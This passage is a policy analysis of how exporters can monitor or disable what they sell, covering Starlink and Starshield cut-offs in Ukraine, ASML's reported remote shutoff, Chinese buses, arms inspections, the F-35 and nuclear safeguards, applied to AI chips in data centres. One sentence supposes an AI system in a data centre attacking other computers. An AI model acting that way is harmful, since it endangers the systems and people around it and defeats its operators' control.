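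On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

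If the draft became law, a Chinese company could serve a bank in Riyadh from servers in China without a licence, but it might need one to install the same model in the bank's own data centre. The rule would favour the form of export that gives the Chinese maker the most access to the bank's prompts. Beijing could not recall weights already downloaded, but it could require a licence for the next release, so users of Chinese open models also have to consider who controls the next version.

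## Remote shutdown of exported machines: Starlink terminals, chipmaking tools and buses

A satellite terminal is useless without access to the satellites, whereas an AI model on a ministry's own computers keeps working if its maker withdraws. Ukraine has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, since the first days of Russia's invasion in 2022. In early 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX cut off terminals that Russian forces were using. That October, Ukrainian drones also began to lose their connections when they flew fast, and by December it was still unclear who had decided this.

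### The coverage disputes of 2022

SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine on 26 February 2022, hours after a Ukrainian minister asked Musk for it on Twitter. The Pentagon did not announce a contract for Starlink until 2023, so at first Musk could largely decide where the service worked.

Two of Elon Musk's decisions about Starlink in September 2022 became controversial. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson soon corrected this, saying that coverage had not extended that far and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on.

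The more serious account is a July 2025 Reuters report, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022. At least 100 terminals lost service, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav stalled, though Ukraine retook the town later that autumn. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

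An army can plan around an area that never had coverage, but if Reuters is right about Kherson, soldiers lost their connection in the middle of an operation, with no warning and nobody to appeal to. Musk wrote in March 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, but the buyer cannot enforce a public promise of this kind.

### Blocking Russia's terminals

Russian forces were using Starlink for communications by the end of 2023. In December 2025 they began using it to guide drones on a large scale, and on 26 January 2026 one of these drones circled over Kyiv for several hours. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) explains that Ukraine responded with speed limits and, from 2 February, a list of approved terminals. Civilians register their terminals' identifying numbers at post offices and public service centres, while businesses and the armed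 forces register theirs through separate channels. The Ukrainian government compiles the list, and SpaceX blocks any terminal in the country that is not on it.

The buyer decided who should have access, and the supplier enforced that decision. This probably explains why the measure caused so little diplomatic trouble, even though it let SpaceX disconnect any terminal in Ukraine.

The military effect seems to have been large at first. AFP calculated from the maps of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, that Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days in mid-February, its fastest gains since 2023. The institute thought Ukraine was probably taking advantage of the block in its counterattacks. But Moscow was also restricting Telegram, which its own soldiers used for messaging, so the block may not explain all of the gains.

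Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by about 75% after the block, according to a report linked in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Some of the lost traffic was not Russian, because lawful owners who had not yet registered were also cut off. The defence ministry at first updated the list only once a day, according to *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян* in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, so a unit whose terminal was missing from the list might have had to wait until the next day. People in occupied areas presumably had no safe way to register at all.

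The list also had the usual weakness of customer records. It let the network identify each terminal, but not the person using it. A Russian agent registered more than 1,000 terminals, Khimich reports. In November Ukrainian authorities exposed another scheme, in which two Ukrainians took Russian money to register over 160 terminals in the names of Ukrainian citizens, including children, according to Regionews.UA's *Понад 160 Starlink для армії РФ*. Chinese companies exploit the same weakness when they rent chips through a front company in Singapore.

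### The cap on Ukraine's own drones

Ukraine's armed forces also use Starshield, a more secure version of Starlink for governments and armies, which they obtained through the United States in late 2024. Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army, told Militarnyi that since the block on Russian terminals, Starlink connections in Ukraine have generally dropped out once a terminal is moving at just over 70 km/h. Special accounts exempt Ukrainian military users from this limit.

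On the night of 14 October 2026 the exemption apparently stopped working, and units began losing their connections at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that troops had no warning and had to cancel combat missions. The threshold rose to 160 km/h the next day, but full speed returned only on 24 October, when the defence ministry recorded stable connections above 400 km/h. If Lyukov is right about the accounts, the limit intended to stop Russian drones could now block Ukraine's as well.

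There are at least three accounts of who was responsible:

- Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request.
- Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president decides on any limits.
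- The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk himself had ordered the slowdown, according to Reuters' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports* (2026). Sources told CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* much the same.

The anonymous accounts are compatible, because the White House could have asked for the slowdown and Musk could have ordered it. Lyukov did not rule out a software fault, but that seems less likely now that officials from several places have described an order.

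The disruption returned around 10 November. A Ukrainian official said that 10% of missions were affected on the first day and 50% on the second, and that all of them failed on the third (Ravid, 2026, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*). SpaceX denied this. "There has been no change," an official said (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). On 2 December Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave another explanation, that Starshield was not yet operating in Ukraine because the contracts were unfinished (Militarnyi, 2026, *Rubio*). This is hard to reconcile with a Ukrainian diplomat's statement a month earlier that Ukraine had a contract and urgently wanted to negotiate the next one (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says*).

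Ukraine could measure the speed cap to within a kilometre per hour but could not find out who had set it or why, and a buyer without that information doesn't know whom to persuade to change it.

Civilians may have suffered more than the army. Ukraine uses fast interceptor drones to ram Russia's jet-powered attack drones, and an interceptor that loses its connection at 160 km/h cannot catch them. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reported that President Zelensky blamed the speed cap for successful Russian attacks on electrical substations. Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, 12 times as many as in August. How much harm the cap caused is uncertain, because these are Ukrainian claims and Russia was attacking more heavily anyway.

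### ASML's machines in Taiwan

Starlink's power to shut down terminals remotely is plain to see, but the public evidence that the Dutch company ASML can do the same to its machines comes mainly from one report. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and cost about $200 million or more each. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is the largest buyer of these machines.

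In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML and TSMC could disable the chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. American officials had raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines off remotely, and the Dutch government had simulated an invasion to assess the risk. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the remote shutoff or explained how it works.

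The shutdown was reportedly meant for use against an invader who had seized the machines. TSMC would already have lost them by then, so the shutdown would do it no further harm, and according to Bloomberg it was a party to the plan. Another buyer would want to know whether ASML could also stop the machines against TSMC's wishes, and the public evidence doesn't settle that.

A remote switch may not be necessary to disable captured EUV machines, which need regular servicing and would probably fail before long without ASML's parts and engineers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they depend on materials, spare parts and engineering software from abroad. A remote command would mainly prevent the captor from using the machines before they failed.

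### Ruter's test of Chinese buses

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested whether a manufacturer could interfere with its electric buses. It took a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals and testers could see what each bus tried to send and receive.

Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics. It could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, so in theory it could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

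The tests found no sign that Yutong had used its access to stop a bus, or that anyone could steer one remotely. The cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not send pictures to China. Yutong said it obeyed the law wherever its buses ran and stored its encrypted European data in Frankfurt.

Ruter kept the buses but announced firewalls to keep control local and stricter security requirements for future purchases. It also planned to delay incoming signals so that its staff could examine updates before they reached a bus. In an emergency it could take a bus offline by removing the SIM card, but the bus would then lose useful connected services.

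In Denmark the transport company Movia, which had 469 Chinese electric buses, 262 of them from Yutong, began looking for ways to fix the same vulnerability. The Danish civil protection agency knew of no case of anyone deactivating a bus, but warned that internet-connected systems and sensors could be used to disrupt services. Movia's head of operations pointed out that the problem extended beyond buses, and even beyond vehicles. That seems right, since a company that can repair a machine's software remotely can usually break it the same way.

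### Fast and slow ways to stop a machine

The Yutong bus had no button marked "off" that anybody has reported. Its maker could stop it because it controlled the updates, which is one of several ways in which a supplier can disable a product:

| Means | Likely speed | Example | Buyer's main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a machine from a network | Minutes | Unlisted Starlink terminals | A second network |
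| Sending a command to stop | Minutes | ASML's reported ability in Taiwan | Control of the machine's connection |
| Sending a harmful update | Whenever the machine installs it | The risk in the Yutong buses | Delaying and examining updates |
| Letting a licence or contract lapse | A known date | Ukraine's Starshield contract | Early renewal, or a licence that does not expire |
| Withholding parts, repairs and updates | Weeks to years | Servicing of EUV machines, or of F-35 fighters | Stocks of parts and trained local staff |

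The slower methods give the buyer time to negotiate, find another supplier or go to court. A supplier can also use them more easily without admitting it, because parts can arrive late for many reasons.

A machine's default behaviour matters as much as the speed of a shutdown. A machine with an ordinary off switch keeps running until someone sends a command, but one that needs a new licence every 90 days stops unless someone renews it. A lost connection, a bankruptcy or an unanswered email could then have the same result as a hostile order. The licensed chips that Representative Foster wants to require could work this way, depending on how often they had to check their licences.

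### When is the threat credible?

A supplier that carries out a threat to cut off a customer loses that customer's payments, and other customers may leave. Suppose a company has 20 government customers that each pay $100 million a year. Cutting off one costs it $100 million a year, and if five others then move to a competitor, the annual loss rises to $600 million. A sensible company would accept that loss only for something it valued more, or if it was legally required to.

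A government that orders the cut-off bears little of this loss, so its threats are more credible than the company's own, as the sanctions behind some of Microsoft's withdrawals showed. A threat is also more credible if the supplier can target the cut-off narrowly and the buyer has no substitute. All these conditions held in the case of Ukraine's dependence on Starshield.

But if the October cap was meant as pressure, it achieved little. Washington had been demanding that Ukraine stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026) reports that Zelensky saw the cap as retaliation for his refusal. Cook notes that Ukraine resumed its attacks on the refineries on 15 October, the day after the cap began. The cap could not have stopped them directly, because Starlink was not available to Ukraine over Russian territory.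 The cap ended after criticism from both parties in Congress.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that for a threat to work, the target has to believe it can avoid the harm by complying. Nobody admitted to restricting Starshield, so nobody could credibly promise Ukraine that complying would restore it. Denials may protect a supplier's reputation, but they make the cut-off less useful for bargaining.

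Buyers have good reason to look for alternatives before anyone threatens to cut them off. Suppose a hospital group has a 3% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it $200 million. The expected loss is $6 million a year, so a backup that costs $4 million a year and prevents the loss is worth buying, even though there is a 74% chance that no cut-off will happen in ten years. The group can't wait for a crisis to buy the backup, because the backup may take years to build.

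European governments are learning how long this can take. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, describes the choices:

- OneWeb, the only large European network now in orbit, has more than 600 satellites. But its terminals cost up to $10,000, and even the backpack version weighs about nine kilograms.
- The EU's planned network, IRIS², will not launch its first satellites until 2029.
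- The Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia are exploring a separate network with Ukraine's defence ministry and expect the first satellites of their wider programme to launch in 2028.
- A Ukrainian company and its Danish partner have one test satellite in orbit, which SpaceX launched for them.

SpaceX will also launch OneWeb's replacement satellites, so for a while it will still earn money when customers leave Starlink for OneWeb. Canada has backed its own network with a CA$2.3 billion contract (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup*). SpaceX has probably lost few military users so far, because they have no better alternative. But each alternative that succeeds will weaken future threats to cut off service, including any that SpaceX or Washington might have good reason to make.

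### A data centre with a hospital in it

Suppose that in the data centre from the first section, the hospital group uses 300 of the 10,000 chips and a power grid operator uses another 200 to balance supply and demand. The start-up with a parent company in Shenzhen has 6,000, for which the November rule requires a licence.

A switch for the whole site would stop the start-up, the hospital and the grid operator together. If the exporting state would never accept that, the site's operator can safely ignore the threat of a shutdown. If it would, the host country should not let a hospital depend on the site. A dishonest operator could also deter a shutdown by running the hospital's work on the same chips as the start-up's.

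Closing the start-up's account would be much better. The Starlink list worked in roughly this way. Somebody established which users were legitimate, and the supplier blocked the rest one by one. In a data centre, however, the operator controls the accounts and may be the one breaking the rules. NVIDIA denies that its chips contain a kill switch, and a kill switch alone could not single out the start-up anyway.

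The hospital and grid operator could instead have their own 500 chips, in a separate cluster with no remote shutdown and no expiring licence. If these were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 7.9 million, two-thirds of the threshold in the November rule. An exporting state would lose little by giving up control of a cluster this small. Any shutdown switch would then cover only the other 9,500 chips, so the buyer could reasonably accept one, which it would otherwise have to refuse.

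Slowing the chips down might do less harm than switching them off. A limit on traffic between servers could cripple the start-up's training, which depends on that traffic, but would hardly affect a hospital whose model fits on one server. Customers may still dispute whether a slowdown is happening. The Starshield cap was a limit of this sort, and Ukraine spent weeks arguing with its supplier about whether it existed. To keep its customers' trust, a supplier would have to announce any slowdown and give the reason.

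The best argument for a fast switch is an emergency in which withholding updates would be far too slow, such as an AI system in the data centre attacking other computers. But the operator can cut the power to the racks itself, probably before an official in another country could work out what was happening. A remote switch therefore adds protection mainly when the operator refuses to act or has lost control of the machines. If the operator has lost control, the switch might also fail, because whoever controls the machines may be able to block the command.

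Stolen chips are an easier case, as ASML's machines would be after an invasion. Switching off chips that really are stolen harms only the thief. But a failed location check would not prove theft, so the exporter would first need an inspection or some other confirmation.

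## Arms exports: end-use monitoring and dependence on the seller

In end-use monitoring, an exporting state checks that a buyer keeps and uses what it bought as agreed. American officials have been inspecting exported weapons in foreign depots for decades, with the buyers' written consent. These inspections are the closest existing model for visits to data centres abroad.

### The law and the two programmes

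Under the Arms Export Control Act, a government that buys American weapons promises to use them only for agreed purposes, not to pass them to anyone else without American consent, and to guard them about as well as the United States would. It also agrees to let American officials check that it keeps these promises. A substantial violation can make the country ineligible for further sales.

In 1996 Congress required a monitoring programme that gives "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that buyers keep these promises, according to GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025). GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Two programmes now do this monitoring.

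**Blue Lantern** covers weapons that companies sell abroad under a State Department licence. Officials can check a sale before they grant the licence, between the licence and the shipment, or after delivery. Checks before shipment establish whether the buyer exists and placed the order, while checks after delivery establish whether the goods arrived and stayed with the buyer.

**Golden Sentry** is the Pentagon's programme for monitoring arms that the US government sells or gives to other governments. Most items get only routine monitoring, in which American embassy staff must observe at least one item or group of items per country each quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. For 19 types of sensitive item, the rules require enhanced monitoring, in which inspectors see every item in the country at least once a year and check the security of the site where it is stored. A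 training text from the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation University (DSCU) lists Javelin, Stinger and Tomahawk missiles and night vision devices among these items.

In May 2026 the Pentagon tightened the criteria for enhanced monitoring, following an executive order on arms transfers. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which runs Golden Sentry, tells officials in *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) to consider whether losing an item would reveal critical military technology, compromise encrypted communications, or put an easily hidden weapon in the hands of terrorists or insurgents. All three criteria concern an item reaching the wrong people, not what the buyer itself might do with it.

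### Inspecting a depot of Stinger missiles

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired missile that can bring down an aircraft, so a single stolen one matters. The checklist in DSCA's *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring (EUM) STINGER Missile and Gripstock Inventory Standardized Procedures* (2005) is old, but it gives a good picture of an enhanced inspection:

1. The inspector brings the sales contract and a list of the serial numbers of every missile sold to the country.
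2. At the depot, the inspector looks at the guards, the lighting and the fence, which should be six feet high with barbed wire on top.
3. The steel door should have two high-security padlocks with different keys. The inspector reads the lists of people who may use each key, because nobody should be on both.
4. Inside, the inspector compares the number on each box with the list and looks for broken seals. A humidity indicator in the box should be blue. Pink may mean that the missile is gone or that the packaging has failed.
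5. If a box looks wrong or feels light, the inspector opens it. The checklist warns that a thief could cut through the bottom of a wooden crate, take the missile and leave the seal intact.
6. The inspector reviews the buyer's own records, since two of its staff have to count the missiles together at regular intervals.

The buyer must keep the gripstock, the reusable trigger unit needed to fire the missile, in a separate store. After the visit, the embassy gives the buyer its findings and asks it to report within 60 days what it has done about any faults, according to DSCU.

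Buyers usually know in advance that inspectors are coming. For the larger visits by headquarters staff, DSCA's *End Use Monitoring (EUM)* calls for an annual schedule and a list of items to be inspected, fixed 60 days ahead. This notice gives a careless buyer time to repair a fence, but it does little to help hide a missing missile, because a replacement would have the wrong serial number. It would help a data centre operator much more, because 60 days is ample time to remove a forbidden customer, and the operator could take the customer back after the inspectors left.

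### What the inspectors found

The State Department closed more than 350 Blue Lantern cases in fiscal 2025 and judged 27% of them unfavourable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm reported in *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* that more than a third were unfavourable the year before. The most common cause in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. Officials found damaging information about the foreign party in 29 cases and could not confirm the order or delivery in 20. They could not establish that the foreign party existed in nine, and found a lack of secure storage in only five.

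These figures do not mean that buyers misuse a quarter of American arms exports, because officials choose many cases that already look suspicious. A watch list of about 295,000 names helps them choose. They reviewed more than 173,000 possible matches with that list but began only about 390 checks. The regional rates also rest on few cases. The unfavourable rate for South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50%, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the new checks.

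Blue Lantern is useful because the department can respond to a check by refusing a licence, removing a company from a pending sale or referring the case for enforcement. It can do much of this before anything leaves the United States, whereas a location check detects diversion only after the chips have left.

Golden Sentry's record is harder to judge because the government has kept poor track of what happened after its inspectors reported problems. In February 2025 the Pentagon's list had 158 possible violations, most of them reported since 2019. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that the State Department, which is supposed to investigate them, had recorded nothing about the status or findings of 76 of them. The department had reported three violations to Congress, and for most of the others it could not show that it had considered whether the law required a report.

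Some of the neglected incidents were serious. In one, an adversary had reportedly obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was on the list. The case was marked closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO that he had never investigated it. GAO also examined 12 incidents in 12 countries and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation.

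The State Department agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, which include time limits for investigations and proper records, but GAO still lists them all as open. Kathi Lynn Austin of the Conflict Awareness Project, which investigates arms trafficking, told the news site The Intercept that the findings were "really shocking". Her reaction is understandable, though the 158 incidents range from missing missiles to breaches of storage rules, and some turned out not to be violations.

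In one case where the department did follow up and confirmed a transfer violation, it paused security assistance to the country and moved millions of dollars elsewhere. Inspections can work, but only if somebody acts on the findings. BIS is a small agency that would have to deal with thousands of unanswered pings, so it should expect the same problem with follow-up.

### Inspections in wartime

War makes inspections much harder. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) examined monitoring after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Noury reported in Defense News that by November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the items in Israel that required enhanced monitoring, down from 69% before the war. Travel restrictions, staff shortages and the fighting kept embassy staff from doing most of the required inspections, and much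 of the equipment was already with Israeli units. The Jerusalem Post reported that the auditors did not take the gaps as evidence that Israel had misused any of the equipment.

Before the attack, almost a third of the items lacked records, even though Israel is a close ally with a large American presence and the auditors considered the embassy largely compliant during that period.

More staff and attention can improve monitoring, as Ukraine shows. In January 2024 the inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion of sensitive equipment sent there by mid-2023. According to The Intercept, later reviews found a marked improvement after the Pentagon added staff and expanded monitoring.

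The Pentagon also changed the rules in 2022 to let a country at war count the weapons itself and send in the results. That country's staff can use approved barcode scanners, and the American database then marks the items "Observed by Partner Nation". This is weaker evidence than an American inspection, but much better than none. Data centres in the Gulf, some of which have already come under Iranian attack, might need a similar arrangement. Unlike missiles, the chips could sign their own reports.

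### Custody is easier to check than use

The inspections test the buyer's three promises very unevenly:

| Promise | How inspectors test it | The equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Not to transfer the item | Serial numbers, seals, the buyer's records | Stocktakes, location verification |
| To keep it secure | Visits to storage sites | Guards, access logs, checks on staff |
| To use it only for agreed purposes | No systematic test; tips, news reports and intelligence | Usage audits |

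GAO found in 2022 that the checks in the Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme were not designed to detect misuse by the buyer. It recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether the programme gave reasonable assurance that buyers were not misusing the equipment. The Pentagon had not completed that evaluation by December 2025. Officials had learned of 12 of the 158 incidents from the press or social media, much as Microsoft learned from the Guardian what Unit 8200 was storing.

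Even good evidence of misuse may not establish a violation. In one case, officials suspected that a buyer was using an American aircraft for unauthorised purposes. The State Department found no violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. An exporter of AI chips that objects to mass surveillance, for example, would have to define it in the contract before any monitoring could establish a breach.

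Checking that a buyer still has a missile is a fair substitute for monitoring its use. A Stinger can be fired only once, so an intact crate is good evidence that nobody has used it. But a chip has to run to be worth anything, and it can serve a hospital in the morning and a weapons laboratory at night without moving or showing wear, so checking that the buyer still has it doesn't show how it is used.

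The rule against transfers also means something different for data centres. It bars an arms buyer from giving possession of the arms to anyone except its own officers, employees and agents. But a data centre's business is to let outsiders use its machines, so inspectors would have to check a changing list of customers as well as a fixed list of equipment.

Some of the routine would still carry over. The seller could register every serial number before shipment, certify the building before delivery and do a first count soon after the chips arrive. Requiring two people for access makes as much sense for model weights as it does for missiles. These measures would make diversion and theft harder but would do little about remote use.

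### Does the F-35 have a kill switch?

Inspections let the seller observe a weapon but not disable it. In early 2025 many Europeans began to worry that the United States could also disable the F-35, a stealth fighter made by the American company Lockheed Martin. About 20 countries fly the F-35 or have ordered it. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch was more than a rumour, but he gave no evidence.

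The American office that runs the F-35 programme denied in March 2025 that the aircraft had one. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry also said that nobody could block its jets from outside. These governments had chosen the aircraft and would have been embarrassed by any other answer. But nobody has produced evidence of a switch, and the United States would hardly need one:

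| What the buyer needs | Who controls it | What would happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | The Pentagon, through a shared international pool | More and more aircraft could not fly |
| Mission data, which help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles | Mostly laboratories at an American air base in Florida | The aircraft would fly but would be in more danger from new threats |
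| Software updates | Lockheed Martin and the programme office | Faults would remain, and new weapons might not work |

Spare parts are probably the buyer's greatest weakness. GAO found in 2023 that only about 55% of the American F-35 fleet could carry out its missions, partly because more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. If the United States, which owns the shared pool of parts, struggles to keep its own aircraft flying, a foreign customer with the lowest priority for parts would soon struggle too.

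But cutting off parts works slowly. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its revolution in 1979. After the United States stopped supporting them, Iran kept some flying for more than 40 years by stripping others for parts, making some parts itself and smuggling in the rest. The F-35 depends far more on software and would probably not last as long, but a customer might still get weeks or months of useful flying after being cut off.

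The shared pool also makes it harder for some suppliers to withhold parts from one customer. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 licences for arms exports to Israel but exempted most F-35 parts, saying it could not keep British parts from Israel without disrupting the whole fleet. The Pentagon, which manages the pool, can exclude a customer more easily. In 2019 it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, and Turkey never received the jets it had ordered.

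In 2017 Norwegian officials complained that the F-35's logistics system automatically sent sensitive data to Lockheed Martin. The programme then paid for software that lets each country hold back some of its data. This is a good precedent for data centres, because the supplier still gets the data it needs for maintenance while the buyer controls what else leaves the country. Israel went further and negotiated the right to install its own electronic systems, but few buyers have enough influence to get that concession.

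### The pause in support to Ukraine

The worry about the F-35 spread because the United States had just cut off support to Ukraine. On 3 March 2025, three days after an angry meeting between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, it paused military aid, and it then stopped sharing intelligence. The satellite company Maxar confirmed that Washington had suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that supplied Maxar's images. Forbes reported that the pause had also ended American help in updating the radar jammers on the F-16 fighters that other European countries had donated to Ukraine.

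The weapons already in Ukraine still worked, but some became less useful because Ukrainian forces had less information about where to aim them. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored the aid and intelligence the same day. The pause worked better as pressure than the later, unexplained limits on Starshield because the US government had announced both the pause and its demands. However, Russia did not accept the full ceasefire, so it did not take effect.

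The pause hurt trust well beyond Ukraine. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35 and called buying American weapons a security risk. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, questioned whether his country should buy the aircraft, citing the unpredictability of American policy. In August 2025 Spain ruled out the F-35 in favour of European fighters, though it had other reasons, including support for its own industry.

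Many other governments kept buying American weapons. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35s of a type that can carry American nuclear bombs, and Belgium decided in July to add 11 to its order. Denmark chose a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot in September, but announced in October that it would buy 16 more F-35s. Europe offered a reasonable alternative to the Patriot but no stealth fighter.

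Total American arms sales rose by nearly 4% to $331 billion in fiscal 2025, partly because of European rearmament, according to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*. But the first five months of that year came before the pause, and governments negotiate large orders for years, so the total is weak evidence of the pause's eventual effect.

The EU's new rules for defence loans may matter more. In May 2025 the EU created SAFE, a €150 billion fund for joint purchases of weapons. Components from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few closely associated countries may generally make up at most 35% of a product's cost. For complex systems, including air defence and military AI, the manufacturer must also be able to change the design without permission from a country outside this group. This condition directly addresses dependence on a foreign seller.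 The loans run until 2030, so by late 2026 the rules had had little time to change which weapons European forces use.

### Why buyers accept the terms

The simplest reason buyers accept inspections is that they have few substitutes. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, American weapons made up 64% of the arms that European NATO members imported between 2020 and 2024. A country that wants a stealth fighter this decade has hardly any alternative to buying American. Buyers of advanced AI chips are in much the same position and will probably accept inspections until they have other suppliers.

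Buyers also accept monitoring more readily when they are allies of the United States. A government that relies on American troops to defend it already depends on Washington far more than an annual count of its missiles would make it. It also has its own reasons to want the missiles safe, since terrorists who stole one might use it nearby. But the pause weakened this argument, because buyers can no longer assume that Washington will support friendly countries.

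Buyers also know what they are agreeing to. The standard contract has long required them to allow scheduled inspections and show their records, as in a 2007 DSCA clause, and the agency publishes most of its manual. An inspector who counts crates learns little about the buyer's war plans. Crypto AG's customers never had the chance to accept or refuse known terms, and the public still doesn't know what G42 had to report under its 2025 licence. Exporters of AI chips could publish a standard clause too. Before renting computing power, a bank in Abu Dhabi or a hospital in Kuala Lumpur could then check what an inspector may see.

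Agreeing to inspections is different from agreeing to a cut-off. Ukraine had agreed to let Americans count its Javelins, but this did not protect it when Washington stopped the next delivery. A buyer can negotiate the terms of an inspection, but it can rarely get a seller to promise parts, data and updates through every future political dispute. The buyer can reduce the risk by holding large stocks and training its own technicians. For data centres, this would mean spare chips, tested copies of the software and staff who can run the site without the supplier.

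## Nuclear exports: from the seller's inspectors to international safeguards

American officials still count exported Stinger missiles themselves, but the United States handed most of the inspection of its nuclear exports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors answer to no single government. The United States kept other powers over those exports, including a say in what buyers do with used reactor fuel.

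### From American to international inspectors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the United States export reactors and fuel to countries that signed a cooperation agreement. Turkey signed the first in 1955, and dozens of other countries followed. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so a typical agreement let American officials review the reactor's design, demand records of its fuel and visit to check those records.

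The IAEA opened in 1957, with authority to inspect a sale if the parties asked. Its first job, in 1959, was to safeguard three tonnes of Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor. The United States then began transferring its own inspections to the agency through three-way agreements with the buyer, starting with Japan in 1963. These agreements usually only suspended the American right to inspect, so the United States could resume inspections if the agency's ended.

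At this stage, inspections covered only exported goods, so a country could have an American reactor that inspectors visited and a home-built one that they never saw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material in peaceful use, whoever supplied it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and the IAEA still safeguards only particular facilities and materials there, according to an agency statement reprinted by Energy Jobline (2025).

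### Why both sides preferred an outsider

Sellers worried that if the United States insisted on strict inspections and another supplier did not, buyers could take their orders to the other supplier. A single inspector applying one set of rules removed much of the reason to switch. Its findings were also more useful to third countries. The Soviet Union, for example, would have put little trust in an American certificate for a West German plant.

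Buyers found international inspectors easier to accept than officials of a foreign power. A country that imported from three suppliers could also deal with one set of inspectors instead of three.

During the NPT negotiations, buyers such as West Germany and Japan still worried that inspections would expose their companies' secrets and burden them more than their American competitors. President Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors. Under the model safeguards agreement of 1971, inspectors had to concentrate on certain "strategic points" in each plant, the agency had to protect commercial secrets, and a country could reject individual inspectors. An exporting state that wants outsiders to inspect foreign data centres might have to open some of its own too.

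Iran used one of these concessions, the right to reject inspectors, to bar several of the agency's most experienced ones in 2023. Putting inspections under an international body doesn't rule out espionage either. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a separate UN inspection body in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

### How inspectors look for missing plutonium

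Safeguards combine accounting with surveillance:

1. The country declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant.
2. The plant's operator records every receipt and shipment, and measures its whole stock at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors compare the records with their own counts, weights and samples.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents.
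5. Analysts in Vienna compare the results with other countries' trade reports and with satellite images.

The accounting uses a simple formula:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

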